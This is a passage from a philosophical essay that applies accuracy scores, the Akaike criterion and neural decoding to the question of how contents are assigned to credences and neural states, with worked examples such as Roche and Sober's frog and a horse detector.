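M2 is more accurate under p, but M1 is more accurate under b. This is because a true content scores better than a false one only when the credence is above one half, and b, the square root of p, is above one half whenever p is above one quarter. The state with p = 0.3 therefore counts as doubt under p but as mild confidence under b, which assigns it about 0.55.

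Requiring credences to be probabilities would rule out b, because when p is 0.6 for rain, b is 0.77 for rain and 0.63 for no rain, which add up to about 1.4. But the requirement doesn't settle the numbers if a person may value the same outcome differently in different circumstances. Suppose Marta's choices fit a credence of 0.8 in rain. They fit a credence of 0.4 just as well if everything matters twice as much to her when it rains and a third as much when it doesn't, because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. Both sets of credences obey the laws of probability. Yet her state is more accurate if it rains than if it doesn't when we interpret it as a credence of 0.8, and the reverse is true when we interpret it as 0.4.

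### Different notation or different people

Whether these alternatives are rivals depends on what credences are. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivists, who think credences are only a way of describing patterns in preferences, with realists, who think credences are something in the person that helps cause her preferences. For a constructivist, p and b describe the same preferences, and there is nothing else for either to misdescribe. But then there is also no fact about whether M1 or M2 makes the agent more accurate, except relative to a convention.

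Realists can also accept that p and b are two notations for one quantity, but they have to convert everything else along with the credences. The paper compares this to Hooke's law, on which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. We could record distances on a scale where joining two lengths multiplies their numbers instead of adding them. If we put the new numbers into the old equation, it would imply that a spring at rest exerts a force. The spring hasn't changed, so we have to rewrite the equation to fit the new scale.

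The score has to be converted in the same way. If b is just another way of writing p, the squared error of a state is (b² − t)², not (b − t)², and M1 and M2 again score 0.65 and 0.45. There is a good reason to apply squared error to p rather than to b. A person with b = 0.77 for rain gives rain a weight of 0.6 in her decisions. Using those weights, she expects a squared error of 0.27 from holding 0.77 and only 0.24 from holding 0.6, so she would expect to be more accurate if she replaced every credence with its square.

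This argument works only if b is just notation, but the squaring might instead describe something about the agent. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person's credences pass through a risk function before they affect her choices. Someone whose credences are √p and whose risk function squares them will make the same choices as someone with credences p and no special attitude to risk. On the standard understanding of the theory, these people are psychologically different, because the first is more confident but also more cautious about acting on her confidence. The change from M2 to M1 would then reflect a real difference in how confident the agent is, and we couldn't determine from her preferences which kind of person she is.

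### Credences without preferences

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), rejected both the betting account and the broader accounts that rely on preferences. Betting can mislead because a person who disapproves of gambling may refuse every bet and still think that some things are more likely than others. Against the broader accounts, Eriksson and Hájek imagined a Zen monk who looks at the mountains and has opinions about which ones he is seeing, but doesn't prefer anything to anything else. He has credences, so credences can't consist in preferences.

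Bets can also interfere with what they are supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* concerns cases where a person's credence in a proposition differs from her credence that it would be true if she bet on it. Someone may be fairly sure that she will sleep well tonight but expect a large bet on it to keep her awake, so the price she would pay for the bet understates her credence.

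Eriksson and Hájek concluded that "degree of belief" is a primitive concept, which we understand through its place in a theory of rational belief and decision rather than through a definition. This is a reasonable response to the monk, and it allows p and √p to describe two different monks. However, it doesn't determine which numbers to put into S(g). The surrounding theory connects credences with evidence and action, but an interpreter can't use these connections without knowing the credences' contents. To judge that drumming on the window supports a credence of 0.8, she has to know that the credence is in rain and not, say, the existence of windows. So on the primitivist view, she probably can't settle the numbers before the contents.

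Some approaches derive credences from something other than preferences. Konek examines several ways of constructing them from comparative beliefs, such as being more confident of rain than of snow, and others would derive them from a causal model of the agent. Comparative beliefs would work for the monk, but p and √p put all propositions in the same order, so we can't choose between them using comparisons alone. We would also have to assume something about how the numbers combine, for example that the credences in two incompatible propositions add up to the credence in their disjunction.

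### Whether the number belongs to the content

So far we have treated the number as separate from the proposition. Marta has a credence of 0.8, and its content is that it is raining. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, argues that this separation is partly a matter of description on one attractive theory of content, which treats contents as a measurement system. We assign numbers to sizes because numbers have a structure that matches theirs. A pizza doesn't have its diameter by standing in some special relation to the number fourteen. In the same way, we assign propositions to people's mental dispositions because the logical relations between propositions match the relations between the dispositions. If two dispositions are incompatible, for example, we can assign them propositions that can't both be true.

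A measurement system can also represent the same facts in different ways. We can report a bird's speed and direction separately or report its velocity, which includes both, and it would be silly to argue about which of these is the bird's true "movement content". Carr says the same about a credence of 0.8 in rain and an all-or-nothing belief that the probability of rain is 0.8. Both descriptions can fit the same evidence, the same dispositions to act and the same effects on other mental states. If the measurement theory is correct, they don't describe different psychological states. Carr does not conclude that attributions of content are false, since it can be true that the bird is flying at twenty miles per hour even though we could have used kilometres.

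Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue in *Belief about Probability* that a credence just is a belief about probability, so the number is part of the belief's content. They mean evidential probability, which is how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. The probability can't be objective chance. In an example from Carr, you know that a coin is biased three to one but not in which direction. You are certain that the chance of heads is not one half, yet your credence in heads may well be one half.

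This makes a large difference to the score. On a clear evening, a credence of 0.8 in rain has a squared error of 0.64. If Marta instead fully believes that the probability of rain is 0.8, she has a credence of 1 in a proposition about probability, and her squared error is 0 if that proposition is true and 1 if it is false. Whether it is true depends on whose evidence counts. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that anyone who assesses such a belief should use their own evidence. But an interpreter computing scores already knows whether it rained, so on her evidence the probability of rain is either 1 or 0, and she has to count Marta's belief as false every evening. The same would be true of a belief about the sprinkler, so the two interpretations would tie, each with a squared error of 1.

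She could repair this by measuring the distance between Marta's probability and the one her own evidence supports. The squared distance is (0.8 − 1)² or (0.8 − 0)², which is the original squared error. As with p and √p, the two descriptions agree once we convert the score. But the conversion shows that even philosophers who put the whole credence into the content can't measure accuracy just by checking whether contents are true.

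A more modest redescription, from "0.9 that A" to "0.1 that not-A", leaves the squared error unchanged, since (0.9 − 1)² = (0.1 − 0)² if A is true and (0.9 − 0)² = (0.1 − 1)² if it is false. It does not change the logarithmic score either. This seems right, because few people would think that these are two different states of mind. But it also means that an interpreter can reverse the scale, so that strong activity stands for doubt instead of confidence, and negate every content to compensate. Since this changes none of the scores, something other than accuracy has to settle which end of the scale is certainty.

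### One confident state against eight tentative ones

Even when everyone agrees on the credence attached to each internal state, different accuracy scores can select different interpretations. Suppose an agent has nine internal states, one with a credence of 0.99 and eight with a credence of 0.6. Interpretation A makes the content of the 0.99 state false and the other eight contents true, while Interpretation B does the reverse.

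The table gives the totals for squared error, the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) and the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. The spherical score is 1 − y/√(y² + (1 − y)²), where y is the credence in what turned out true. The last three rows count only four of the eight tentative states.

| States counted | Score | A | B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Squared error | 2.26 | 2.88 | A |
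| All nine | Logarithmic | 8.69 | 7.34 | B |
| All nine | Spherical | 2.33 | 3.56 | A |
| Five | Squared error | 1.62 | 1.44 | B |
| Five | Logarithmic | 6.65 | 3.68 | B |
| Five | Spherical | 1.66 | 1.78 | A |

We can explain the whole table by how much worse a state scores when its content is false instead of true. Under squared error the difference is 0.98 for the confident state and 0.2 for each tentative state, so it takes five tentative states to outweigh the confident one. Under the logarithmic score the differences are 4.60 and 0.41, so it takes twelve. Under the spherical score it takes only four. With eight tentative states, therefore, only the logarithmic score selects B, and with four, only the spherical score selects A.

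An interpreter could have good reasons to count four states instead of eight, even though it may look like cheating. The eight states might come in pairs, such as a state about rain on the street and another about rain on the garden, and the interpreter might decide that each pair is one belief. On Carr's view, the number of attitudes a person has depends on the measurement system, just as we can describe a movement with one velocity or with a speed and a direction. If so, there may be no fact about whether Marta has nine states or five, and under squared error the choice between A and B would depend on how we count them.

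### Arguments for a particular rule

Joyce's argument that credences should be probabilities works for any strictly proper score that meets a few further conditions, so he didn't have to choose one. An interpreter does, because different strictly proper scores rank A and B differently.

Her choice may not even depend on whether the score is proper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, mentions Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared errors, as a natural measure that isn't proper. On this measure, someone with a credence of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.1 in its negation expects credences of 1 and 0 to be closer to the truth than their own. But taking a square root never changes which of two totals is smaller. So if two interpreters judge a single set of states on one occasion, one using squared error and the other Euclidean distance, they will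 choose the same interpretation.

Other arguments for particular scores don't carry over to choosing contents. Joyce required that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them should be less inaccurate than either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, he thought that extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue, though Patrick Maher objected that the condition is much stronger than Joyce supposed. Like strict propriety, the condition doesn't help us choose between contents, because there is no proposition halfway between "it is raining" and "the sprinkler is on".

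Levinstein's own argument is more promising, because it connects the score to what an agent does. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives Alice a utility of −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home gives her −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is x, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of x − 2 and leaving it at home has an expected utility of −4x, so she takes it when x is above 2/5. She therefore makes the same choice whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.95.

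Other decisions have other cut-offs. For a decision with cut-off q, Levinstein scales the losses so that wrongly acting as if the proposition were false costs 1 − q, and wrongly acting as if it were true costs q. Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, so she gives each cut-off a weight m(q), which depends on how likely she is to face it and how much will be at stake. Her expected loss from a credence of x is then

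∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the proposition is true

∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it is false

Mark Schervish proved that these two losses always form a proper score, and that it is strictly proper if m is positive almost everywhere. If m(q) = 2 for every cut-off q, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which is squared error. Setting m(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) gives the logarithmic score. This m puts the most weight on cut-offs near 0 and 1, so the score suits someone who expects important decisions where she needs to be nearly certain. The spherical score gives extra weight to cut-offs near one half.

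The comparison between A and B therefore depends on the agent's decisions. If her important decisions require near-certainty, being wrong once at 0.99 is worse for her than being wrong eight times at 0.6. Levinstein thinks different scores suit different propositions. Whether your credence that your house will burn down is 0.01 or 0.0001 affects how much insurance you buy, so something like the logarithmic score is appropriate, though not for distinctions between one in a million and one in ten million. For rain, most decisions depend on whether your credence is above or below about one half, so the spherical score is a better approximation. Propositions also get different weights, because you are more likely to have to act on whether it will rain than on whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand.

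This flexibility is a problem for choosing contents, because the right score for a state, as well as its weight, now depends on what the state is about. An interpreter could make almost any agent look successful by interpreting all its states as being about grains of sand, since errors about those would carry almost no penalty.

Levinstein's argument also assumes what Zynda questioned, that the agent is an expected utility maximiser with a unique probability function. Levinstein notes that Schervish's theorem needs this idealisation to produce a unique score. His argument can therefore help us choose a score once we have settled on p, but it gives no independent reason to prefer p to √p, or a credence of 0.8 in rain to a credence of 0.4 with different utilities.

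Schoenfield's *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (2022) uses Levinstein's work to answer Oddie's complaint that accuracy ignores closeness to the truth. Greaves and Wallace suggest giving some propositions more weight than others. If there are eight planets, a person who is certain that there are seven and a person who is certain that there is one are right about the same number of propositions, so they are equally accurate if every proposition has equal weight. But the first is right that there are at least six planets, while the propositions the second gets right include odd ones such as "there are either one or eight planets".

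Such weights can reverse the result in Oddie's example of the flag of Suriname, which has one star. There, squared error favoured the person divided between two and three stars over the person certain of two. Over the propositions "at least two stars" and "at least three stars", however, the divided person has the higher total squared error, 1.25 against 1. If we add these two propositions to the original three and give each more than twice the weight of each original one, the person certain of two stars is more accurate overall.

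Oddie argued that no proper score can fully respect closeness to the truth. He required that spreading your credence over several possibilities should never make you more accurate than being certain of whichever of them is closest to the truth. Schoenfield thinks this requirement is too strong. If there are three planets, someone who is certain that there are four and someone who is evenly divided between two and four both put all their credence one planet away from the truth. But the divided person does better on squared error over the possible numbers of planets, because her credence is spread more evenly among the falsehoods. One can care about both closeness and evenness. Schoenfield shows that a weighted version of squared error depends only on the credence given to the truth, closeness to the truth, and evenness among certain falsehoods. She then appeals to Schervish and Levinstein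 to argue that these are what matter in practice when we don't know what decisions lie ahead.

Her results help the interpreter by removing the need to treat all false contents alike. But to use them, the interpreter has to assign the agent credences in a family of related propositions and decide which of these deserve the most weight. The results also don't help with the horse detector. A suitable score might treat mistaking a cow for a horse as a small error, but under the interpretation "horse or cow at night", the detector makes no error at all.

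## Attributing a false belief: Roche and Sober's use of the Akaike criterion

If we choose contents by accuracy, every false belief counts against the interpretation that attributes it. Roche and Sober argue in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* (2020) that the evidence can still favour an attribution that makes an animal wrong more often. Their example is a frog that shoots its tongue at flies and sometimes at beebees, which are small air-gun pellets. Either can put the frog into a neural state, n. When a beebee causes n, the frog is mistaken if n means "that's a fly", but not if n means "that's a fly or a beebee".

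When Roche and Sober tested their 240 combinations of probabilistic theories, they had in mind a question about the nature of content: what makes it the case that n means "fly" and not "fly or beebee"? Here they ask something closer to what counts as evidence that n means "fly", so they call their versions of the disjunction and distality problems epistemological. They can therefore treat a good test result as evidence about n's content without claiming that the content consists in passing the test.

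### Frogs that take risks

The first part of their answer concerns evolution. Suppose all the frogs in a population form beliefs about the same proposition, and each frog does better believing it than disbelieving it when it is true. Then, other things being equal, natural selection favours the frogs that make the fewest mistakes, and errors persist only because perfect reliability is unattainable.

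The result changes if different frogs work with different propositions. A frog with the strategy SAFE has only two beliefs available, "fly or beebee" and "neither". It is never wrong, but it treats flies and beebees alike and eats both. A frog with the strategy RISKY can believe "fly", "beebee" or "neither", and eats only when it believes "fly". It takes a fly for a beebee with probability e₁ and a beebee for a fly with probability e₂. If flies turn up with probability s₁ and are worth b to eat, and beebees turn up with probability s₂ and cost c to eat, then RISKY has the higher expected utility exactly when

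c s₂ (1 − e₂) > b s₁ e₁

The left side is the harm RISKY avoids by leaving beebees alone, and the right side is the food it misses by leaving flies alone.

RISKY can win even if it is hardly ever right about flies and beebees. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, s₁ is 1/8, s₂ is 5/8, b is 2 and c is 80. If both error rates are 0.99, RISKY avoids an average harm of 80 × 5/8 × 0.01 = 0.5 per encounter, and misses food worth 2 × 1/8 × 0.99, or about 0.25. Roche and Sober present this as a possibility, not a finding about actual frogs, but they think the conditions are common in nature, where things that are bad to eat often outnumber the good ones and harm an animal more than the good ones help it. They conclude that animals with beliefs probably have some false ones.

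This argument takes the contents of RISKY's beliefs for granted. RISKY's success depends only on what it eats, so if its beliefs were "looks like a fly" and "looks like a beebee", it would eat the same things and make no mistakes. Selection favours finer discrimination, which involves error only on some interpretations. And a frog that snaps at every beebee behaves like SAFE, so the argument gives us no reason to attribute a mistake to it. Roche and Sober accept that we can't infer which false beliefs a particular animal has from general considerations about evolution, and they use statistics to identify them.

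### Why a better fit can predict worse

Scientists can make a theory fit their data perfectly by making it complex enough, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes on Ockham's razor, but such theories often predict new data badly. Roche and Sober's example is fifteen points on a graph that lie close to a straight line. One model is a line plus random scatter, with three adjustable parameters: the slope, the intercept and the amount of scatter. The other is a polynomial with fifteen adjustable parameters, which can pass through every point. Its curve bends to fit chance features of this sample that the next sample won't share, which statisticians call overfitting.

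The Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, is a way of correcting for it. In its usual form,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability of the data when those parameters take the values that make the data most probable. Lower is better. (Roche and Sober use ln L − k, for which higher is better. The figures here are in the usual form.) Since we choose the parameters to suit the data we have, ln L overstates how well the model will do on new data. Hirotugu Akaike showed that, under certain conditions, it does so by about one unit per parameter on average. The penalty corrects for this, so AIC estimates the model's predictive accuracy.

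The polynomial gives the fifteen points a probability of 1, so its AIC is 30. If the line gives them a probability of 2/3, its AIC is 6.8. The line would still have the better AIC even if it gave them a probability of one in 100,000.

A model can have the lower AIC even if we know it is false. If we add random scatter to the polynomial, the straight line becomes a special case of it, so the line cannot be more probable than the polynomial, but it may still predict better. Roche and Sober say they are interested in the predictive accuracy of claims about what n means, not in whether those claims are true. This concession matters to anyone who hoped to use AIC to find the correct interpretation.

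When the data are a series of yes-or-no outcomes, −ln L is the total logarithmic score of the fitted model's predictions. But the forecaster here is the scientist, who uses what is in front of the animal to predict its internal state.

### Flies, beebees and AIC

To use AIC, Roche and Sober need to turn a hypothesis about meaning into a model that predicts something. They assume that n means P precisely when P is a positive causal factor for n, which roughly means that P makes n more likely when other causes are held fixed. They also assume that "n means P" has the same AIC as "P causes n". They don't claim that the first assumption is an adequate theory of content, but they hope that what they learn from it will also apply to better theories.

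The data are how often n occurs when there is a fly, a beebee, both or neither. The model Flies Only gives n one probability when there is a fly and another when there isn't, whether or not there is a beebee. Flies-or-Beebees gives n one probability when at least one of the two is present and another when neither is. Each model has one adjustable parameter, the amount by which the cause raises the probability of n (or two, counting the background probability). Because the models have the same number of parameters, the Akaike criterion penalizes them equally and favors the one that fits better. This will be Flies Only if n is frequent when there is a fly and much less frequent otherwise, even if beebees have a small effect.

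Suppose, to invent some figures, that we watch the frog on 300 occasions.

| What is present | n occurs | n does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Fly only | 95 | 5 |
| Beebee only | 55 | 45 |
| Neither | 35 | 65 |

The best-fitting probabilities are 0.95 and 0.45 for Flies Only, and 0.75 and 0.35 for Flies-or-Beebees. We can also compute squared error by treating n as a credence of 0.9 and its absence as a credence of 0.1.

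| Model | AIC | False beliefs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies Only | 319 | 90 of 185 | 0.263 |
| Flies-or-Beebees | 358 | 35 of 185 | 0.237 |

Flies Only predicts n better, although it makes the frog less accurate. The frog's response rate to beebees, 0.55, is closer to its background rate of 0.35 than to its rate for flies, so grouping beebees with the background improves the predictions. But 0.55 is also above one half, so the frog is right more often if beebees count as part of the content.

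Roche and Sober present this kind of result as conflicting with Donald Davidson's principle of charity. On a simple version of that principle, we should interpret speakers as holding true beliefs as much as possible, so an interpretation on which all of someone's beliefs are true is always better than one on which 90% are. If AIC is a good guide, the first interpretation is not always better.

However, Roche and Sober also describe a model on which flies and beebees both cause n, but to different degrees. This model has three probabilities, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.35, and its AIC on the 300 occasions is 313, lower than either of the others. On this model the responses to beebees are not mistakes, because beebees are among the causes that fix what n means. If the other figures stay the same, Flies Only has a lower AIC than this model only if the frog responds to at most 44 of the hundred beebees,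 compared with 35 responses when nothing is there. So once we include all the models, AIC favours treating the response to beebees as a mistake only when there is little evidence that beebees cause it. This is awkward, because the disjunction problem is about a state that beebees do cause.

### Flies or the frog's retina

For the distality problem, Roche and Sober compare Flies Only, which has one parameter, with a ten-parameter model on which ten different retinal states cause n, each raising the probability of n by a different amount. Suppose the data have a probability of 9/10 on the retinal model and 1/10 on Flies Only. The AIC is then 20.2 for the retinal model and 6.6 for Flies Only, so the criterion favors Flies Only despite its much worse fit. Unlike in the disjunction case, the penalty for extra parameters decides the result.

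The result depends on how we describe the retina. If all ten retinal states raise the probability of n by the same amount, the retinal model needs only one parameter. With the same fit, its AIC is 2.2, and it wins. Roche and Sober point this out themselves. They reply that different retinal states often affect a neural state to significantly different degrees, as they take research on size and shape constancy to suggest. (Size constancy is our tendency to see a person walking away as staying the same size, although the image on the retina shrinks.)

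It also depends on how much data there is, because ln L changes in proportion to the number of observations while the penalty stays fixed. If we combined five data sets like this one, with the same fit in each, the AIC would be 25.0 for Flies Only and 21.1 for the retinal model. This is reasonable for an estimate of predictive accuracy, since a simple model is often the safer choice when observations are few. But a fly affects n only through the retina, so the retinal model should generally fit at least as well, and if it fits even slightly better per observation, the AIC will favour it given enough data. Whether n is about flies presumably doesn't depend on how much data the scientist collects.

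The causal assumption doesn't settle the matter without AIC either. Roche and Sober showed in their paper on disjunction and distality that a similar theory, on which a state means whatever raises its probability, gives the state several contents at once, because the fly and the retinal state both raise its probability. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that recent theories based on information also attribute contents at the wrong distance and don't fully solve the problem of error.

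### The hundred encounters again

We can run the same test on the horse detector, counting a reading of 0.9 as firing and a reading of 0.1 as not firing. If the hypothesis is "horse", the detector fires for all 50 horses and for 10 of the 50 cows, so the estimated rates are 1 and 0.2. This gives

ln L = 50 ln 1 + 10 ln 0.2 + 40 ln 0.8 ≈ −25.0

and an AIC of 2 × 2 + 50.0, or about 54. If the hypothesis is "horse or cow at night", the detector fires on all 60 occasions when the content is true and on none of the 40 when it is false. The rates are 1 and 0, ln L is 0, and the AIC is 4. "Looks like a horse" also gets 4.

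Both hypotheses have two rates, so the penalty doesn't help "horse". If we counted an extra parameter for the disjunction because it mentions cows, its AIC would rise only to 6, and it would need 26 extra parameters to lose. "Horse" would lose by a wide margin even if there were few mistakes. With one cow at night and 49 by day, its AIC would be about 14.

"Horse" does better if the mistakes are less systematic. If the detector fires for only four of the ten cows at night, the AIC is 32 for "horse" and 43 for "horse or cow at night". But if those four were the only ones standing side-on, then "horse, or cow standing side-on at night" again has an AIC of 4. The interpreter has put the complexity into the content, where AIC doesn't count it. Malcolm Forster and Sober described the general difficulty in 1994 as the sub-family problem. Fatollahi and Alishahi explain in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family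 Problem for Model Selection* (2022) that it arises when someone artificially constructs a maximally simple model that fits the data extremely well.

One should not take these figures too literally, because AIC is less well justified when an estimated rate is 0 or 1. The standard derivation assumes that the true value of a parameter is not at the edge of its permitted range. Mitchell, Allman and Rhodes (2022), in *A generalized AIC for models with singularities and boundaries*, illustrate this with a model in which a coin can favour heads but not tails. If the coin is fair, the best estimate of its chance of heads in large samples is exactly one half about half the time. The model has, in effect, half a parameter, and the correct penalty is 1 instead of 2. The penalty can also be wrong away from such edges. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) points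 out that basing it on the number of parameters is an approximation for large samples.

In the horse example, an estimated rate of 0 for daytime cows would also give the fitted model an infinite logarithmic penalty if the detector ever fired for one. A crude fix, adding one imaginary firing and one imaginary failure to fire to each group before estimating the rates, shrinks the gap between the two hypotheses only from 50 to about 48. The problem with the rates therefore doesn't explain why "horse" loses.

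### What the argument establishes

Roche and Sober claim only that, for some possible data, the hypothesis that attributes more false beliefs has the better AIC. The horse detector doesn't refute this. But they describe Flies-or-Beebees as a model of a frog that is completely insensitive to the difference between flies and beebees, and the detector is just as insensitive to the difference between horses and cows at night. So their method favours the disjunction in a case where most people would say the detector is mistaken.

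A defender could object that the test leaves out the most relevant evidence. The models predict when n occurs or when the detector fires, but not what the animal does next. If the woman at the window goes outside with a saddle, "horse" may explain this better than "horse or cow at night". One could build a model that also predicts her behaviour, but it would need parameters for her desires and other beliefs. Roche and Sober's two assumptions don't show how to build one, because they connect the meaning of n only to its causes.

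Some contents can't be included in the comparison. Roche and Sober note that data about flies and beebees don't let us assess the hypothesis that lumps of coal cause n, because we can't estimate a rate for coal. The same difficulty arises for what Angela Mendelovici calls reliable misrepresentation. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone represents objects as intrinsically heavy, although nothing is. This would explain why the person expects an object that is hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the Moon. But we can't estimate a rate for intrinsically heavy objects, so the hypothesis has no AIC, however well it explains the mistake. Marc Artiga has defended teleosemantics against such examples, and Mendelovici has replied.

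There seems to be no published reply to the frog paper, but philosophers have discussed Sober's earlier use of model selection to argue that chimpanzees reason about other animals' minds. One difficulty in that debate, known as the logical problem, is that a chimpanzee can find out what another chimpanzee sees or wants only through observable cues, so it is hard to show that it represents more than those cues. This is similar to the distality problem, with another animal's mind in place of the fly. According to *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews 2016), Sober suggests how researchers might uncover the mechanism that connects what the chimpanzee observes to its social behaviour. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) argues that Sober's approach doesn't adequately answer the logical problem, but that applying model selection to the chimpanzee's own models of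 behaviour can, since an animal may predict others better with a simpler model.

Roche and Sober similarly conjecture that natural selection favours frog brains whose models balance fit against simplicity, and that such brains sometimes form false beliefs for the same reason that scientists use models that don't fit their data perfectly. This might explain why error is common. The explanation doesn't require anyone to choose an interpretation by AIC, but it assumes that we know what the frog's models are about.

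Others have questioned whether AIC can justify a preference for simplicity. *Sober as a Judge* (2016) raises doubts about Sober's reliance on the large-sample behaviour of such criteria and on their use of the number of adjustable parameters. Sober has responded. *The Material Theory of Induction* argues that AIC does not support a universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the case. In the frog example, the relevant fact is whether different retinal states affect n to different degrees, since this determines whether the retinal model needs ten parameters or one.

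## Neurons whose signals are decoded by least squared error

Roche and Sober treated the frog's neural state n as something that either occurs or doesn't. But neurons fire faster or slower, so a neuroscientist can also ask what value of some quantity, such as a speed or an angle, their activity stands for. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) developed a theory of content from the mathematics neuroscientists use to answer this question. He uses squared error to work out how to read a quantity off the neurons once we have decided which quantity to look for, but he uses a separate criterion, rather than squared error, to determine what the neurons are about.

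### From a quantity to firing rates and back

Suppose x is the direction in which an animal's eyes are pointing, from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Each neuron i in some group fires at a rate a_i(x) that depends on x. Eliasmith calls this encoding. Decoding goes the other way, from the firing rates to an estimate of x:

x_est = Σ a_i(x) φ_i

Here φ_i, which Eliasmith writes as k_i, is a fixed weight for neuron i. The best weights minimise the squared difference between x_est and x, averaged over the range of x and over the noise in the firing rates.

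For an example with invented numbers, take two neurons with the rates

a₁(x) = (1 + x)/2 and a₂(x) = (1 − x)/2

where 1 is the fastest that either neuron can fire. When x is 0.6, they fire at 0.8 and 0.2. The weights φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = −1 give an estimate of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and they recover every other value of x exactly too, so the squared error is zero.

Now add independent noise with a variance of 0.04 to each rate. The same weights then have an average squared error of 0.08. If we use φ and −φ instead, and all values of x are equally common, the average is

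(1 − φ)²/3 + 0.08φ²

which is lowest, at 0.065, when φ is about 0.81. The best decoder therefore pulls its estimates towards the centre. When x is 0.6, its estimate averages 0.48, which is wrong but less scattered than before. Eliasmith uses the language of measurement here: a measurement is accurate if it is close to the right value, and a set of measurements is precise if they agree with each other. Squared error counts both. At x = 0.6, it is 0.013 for the inaccuracy plus 0.052 for the scatter. This is one reason he prefers to call representations better or worse instead of right or wrong.

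Decoders of this general kind work well on real neurons. In an experiment that Eliasmith describes, Warland and colleagues moved a single hair on one of the two rear appendages that a cricket uses to detect air currents, and recorded the spikes of the attached neuron. They replaced each spike with a curve of fixed shape and added up the curves. The sum closely followed the movement of the hair.

### Squared error doesn't choose the quantity

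The researchers set out to reconstruct the movement of the hair. Like Brier's forecasters, they fixed the content first and then looked for the best numbers. If we let the content vary too, squared error is a poor guide to what the neurons represent. Without noise, the two neurons also encode 3x + 1 perfectly, with weights of 4 and −2. We can even decode the constant 0 by setting both weights to zero, which gives no error even with noise. If we look for the quantity that can be decoded most accurately, we therefore end up with a trivial one, just as an interpreter who could choose the horse detector's credences would have picked the tautology.

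We could avoid the constant by dividing the error by the variance of the quantity, and 3x + 1 is arguably only x in different units. But when the eyes follow a moving object, the same weights also decode the object's position fairly well, and the object's position is not eye position in different units. Eliasmith thinks the neurons are about the eyes because their activity depends more strongly on eye position than on any set of moving objects.

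This applies what he calls the statistical dependence hypothesis. Two events are statistically dependent if the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. According to the hypothesis, a neural state is about whichever of its causes or effects it depends on most strongly across all stimulus conditions. Energy must pass between the state and what it is about, in either direction. Otherwise, your neural states might be about mine when we look at the same cat, because our states may match each other better than they match the cat. No energy passes between our states, so the requirement rules this out.

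To allow for error, Eliasmith also asks what the state depends on most strongly under the conditions at the time. The state misrepresents that thing if its content doesn't fit it. For example, a fly's H1 neuron responds to horizontal motion, and across all conditions its activity depends most strongly on velocity, so its content is that something is moving at a certain velocity. If an experimenter flashes several stationary lights in quick succession, the neuron responds to the flashes as though something were moving. Its content is the same as before, but nothing is moving, so it misrepresents the flashes.

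### Frequent false alarms

On Eliasmith's theory, as on Millikan's, a state can have a content that is usually false when the state occurs. Eliasmith considers a bird that readily classifies things as cats. To add some numbers, suppose that one in a hundred of the animals it meets is a cat, and that its alarm state occurs for 90% of the cats and 60% of the other animals. Only about 1.5% of the alarms are then correct. Eliasmith measures dependence here by dividing the probability of the state given the cause by the state's overall probability. This ratio is 1.49 for cats and 0.995 for other animals, so the alarm means "cat". If we treated each alarm as a credence of 0.9, the average squared error would be 0.80 for "cat" and 0.02 for "not a cat", and we would choose the wrong content by minimizing it.

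Marius Usher's theory is similar. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), he proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, regardless of what caused it on a given occasion. He specified this class using mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. As Artiga and Sebastián summarise it, the state must carry more information about what it represents than about anything else. Usher also thinks a statistical theory can do without biological functions. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, he argued that an account based on categorisation and statistics fits neuroscientific practice better, and also fits our intuitions about the swamp creature.

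The ratio compares two events. Another measure of the dependence, average mutual information, also takes into account the occasions when the state doesn't occur. Here are both measures for the hundred encounters with the horse detector, counting a reading of 0.9 as the state.

| Content | Ratio | Average mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| Cow | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Horse or cow at night | 1.67 | 0.97 |
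| Looks like a horse | 1.67 | 0.97 |

Neither measure singles out "horse". The ratio has the same denominator for every content, so choosing the content with the highest ratio amounts to choosing the one that makes the state most probable, which is one of the theories Roche and Sober had already found inadequate. This can also select contents that are too narrow. Suppose half of all encounters are with horses, and a detector fires for 95% of white horses, 85% of the equally common brown ones and 10% of everything else. The ratio is higher for "white horse" than for "horse", so the detector's firing would mean "white horse".

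Average mutual information gives the right interpretation of this second detector, with 0.53 bits for "horse" and 0.23 for "white horse". But it favors the disjunction in the hundred encounters. It also can't distinguish "horse" from "cow" in a field containing only horses and cows, because learning whether an animal is a cow is then exactly as informative as learning whether it is a horse. It can therefore show that the detector separates horses from cows, but not which of the two a high reading indicates.

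Eliasmith's reply to the disjunction is that a content we are testing across all stimulus conditions can't include a stimulus condition, so "cow at night" is not a candidate. The remaining choice between "horse" and "cow" is easy to make using the ratio. The reply also excludes "cow standing side-on at night", which is an advantage over squared error and AIC, since neither restricts which contents are candidates.

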